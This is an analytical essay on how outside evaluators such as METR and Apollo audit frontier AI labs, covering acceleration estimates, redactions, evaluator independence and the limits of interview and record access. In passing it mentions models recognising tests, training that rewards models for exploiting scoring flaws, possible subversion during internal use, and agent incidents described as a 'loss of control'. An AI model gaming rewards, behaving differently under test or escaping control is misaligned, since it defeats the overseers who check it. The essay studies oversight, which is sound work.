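METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how fast Anthropic is improving its models and already offers evidence of what outsiders can learn from this kind of access. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

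METR wanted to know whether AI systems are speeding up the development of their successors, because dangerous abilities could then appear sooner than safety measures. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered computing power, staff numbers, use of AI and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR neither asked for nor received access to those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for information.

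Most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

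That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

The estimated acceleration also depends on the earlier growth rate. Suppose a company's score rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the early period was unusually slow and the company's normal pace was 13 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.5 times normal. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have had such a slow period, so METR could be overestimating the company's acceleration.

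The unreleased models mattered because public releases give an incomplete record. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Their scores made a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who saw only the public models could still have made a case for a single jump.

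METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but considered this very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish.

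### A public report that understated the pace

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR compared this with a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

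The public statement was true of that estimate, because 1.97 is less than 2, but it was misleading. Most readers would not take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a figure only 1.5% short of 2. METR found the problem by comparing two versions of a document, much as in a two-source audit. Outsiders with only the public version could not make that comparison.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because such a threshold is meant to give a company time to act before the risk becomes high. Based on the new report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

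METR had less access in its earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report so METR could assess the company's argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claims about automated research. Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording. By November, wider access had given METR enough data to make its own estimate.

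### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and give competitors a roadmap, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

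His argument is reasonable for a detailed description of a better training method, but it is harder to judge overall because readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence fits that description. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the decision, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and tried to reduce the problem with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

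The redactions do not seem to have protected Anthropic's reputation, since METR still published its finding about the August report and its doubts about the early warning threshold. But a reader who disagrees with METR's estimate cannot examine most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic could let a second evaluator check METR's reasoning against the same evidence without making any trade secrets public.

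Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, but the embedded team's agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, so the study does not test the new terms. The embedded team's first report will be a better test, particularly if it includes the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed in November.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It does accept free use of their models, as in the Hugging Face investigation. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a consulting fee, but METR still needs the companies' permission to do this work. Experts have questioned the evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

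Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Commercial firms may find these conditions harder to meet than a donor-funded nonprofit would. Accenture advises other businesses on how to use AI, so readers of a report by Faculty would need to know how much of that work involves Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with a client that may want to buy it.

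The number of evaluators is another concern. Anthropic compares its programme to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Six people each reading one item a minute for six hours a day would need about 32 working days to read the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

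John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, welcomes the programme and points out that companies rarely give outsiders this much access voluntarily. Six people can also do a lot if they choose their own questions. METR's smaller team found the discrepancy in the August report because it could compare the two versions, and a larger team without the private version would have missed it. Krell's objection applies more strongly to a claim that the evaluators have checked the whole company.

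Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. A company can end or refuse to renew a voluntary arrangement, but a court can order the company to hand over documents. California sued OpenAI in November over its safety practices, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawyers in that case may obtain records that OpenAI's assessors have not seen, though a ruling may take years.

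### What deeper access makes harder to game

An assessor who can query saved versions of a model herself, and compare them with the version in use, can check whether the company has altered the model's answers for an auditor or tested a different model. She can also read records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, which helps if the model recognises tests. Apollo's third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, depends on this kind of evidence. If Apollo finds misbehaviour in those records, nobody can dismiss it as a reaction to an artificial test.

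Assessors with access to training records can also read a model's attempts and the rewards it received, and look for cases where training rewarded the model for exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Apollo's first report is about such cases.

A company can still influence the result by choosing what the evaluator examines. If it selects the training run, the assessment won't cover faults in other runs. It can also choose which employees she interviews. Suppose 20 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious fault and the evaluator can interview 50. If she picks them at random, she has about a 65% chance of interviewing at least one who knows. If the company picks them and leaves those 20 out, she won't learn of the fault from the interviews, even if everyone answers honestly.

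There is no evidence that OpenAI has chosen staff in this way. It may have approved the people who know most about the four claims, which would make the interviews more useful than interviews with randomly selected staff. But Apollo cannot easily tell a helpful list from a selective one. It could ask OpenAI to add a few employees whom Apollo picks at random, and state in its report whether OpenAI agreed. METR's proposal of 14 October goes further and asks developers to allow private interviews with staff.

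Access alone also does not stop employees from keeping sensitive discussions out of written records once they know evaluators will read them. Private interviews would help with that too, since an employee could describe an unrecorded conversation. The restrictions on contact at OpenAI therefore remove one of the best checks on incomplete records.

### Four months is not continuous

Apollo's four months at OpenAI are better described as a long one-off audit. Its access covers agreed models and periods, and its two reports will describe those. Leading companies release new models so often that OpenAI could well release another before Apollo has finished. Apollo's conclusions about training incentives might still apply to the new model if OpenAI trained it in the same way, but someone would have to check whether they do.

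The November study shows that even a detailed assessment can quickly fall behind new models. METR published its doubts about the models of 15 July on 5 November, 113 days later, by which time Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. METR may have raised its concerns with the company earlier, but the public did not learn of them until November. By contrast, METR published its estimate of the pace of development a week after its work at Anthropic ended.

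METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to continuous auditing. It assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company had released anything. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose.

METR's team at Anthropic could come closer still to continuous auditing, because it has standing access to internal systems and can follow incidents as they happen. To make its work continuous, the team would also have to repeat its important checks after each new model or major change in training, and publish quickly enough for readers to act on the results. OpenAI could get a similar benefit from Apollo's pilot if it let the assessors return whenever a change cast doubt on one of the four claims.
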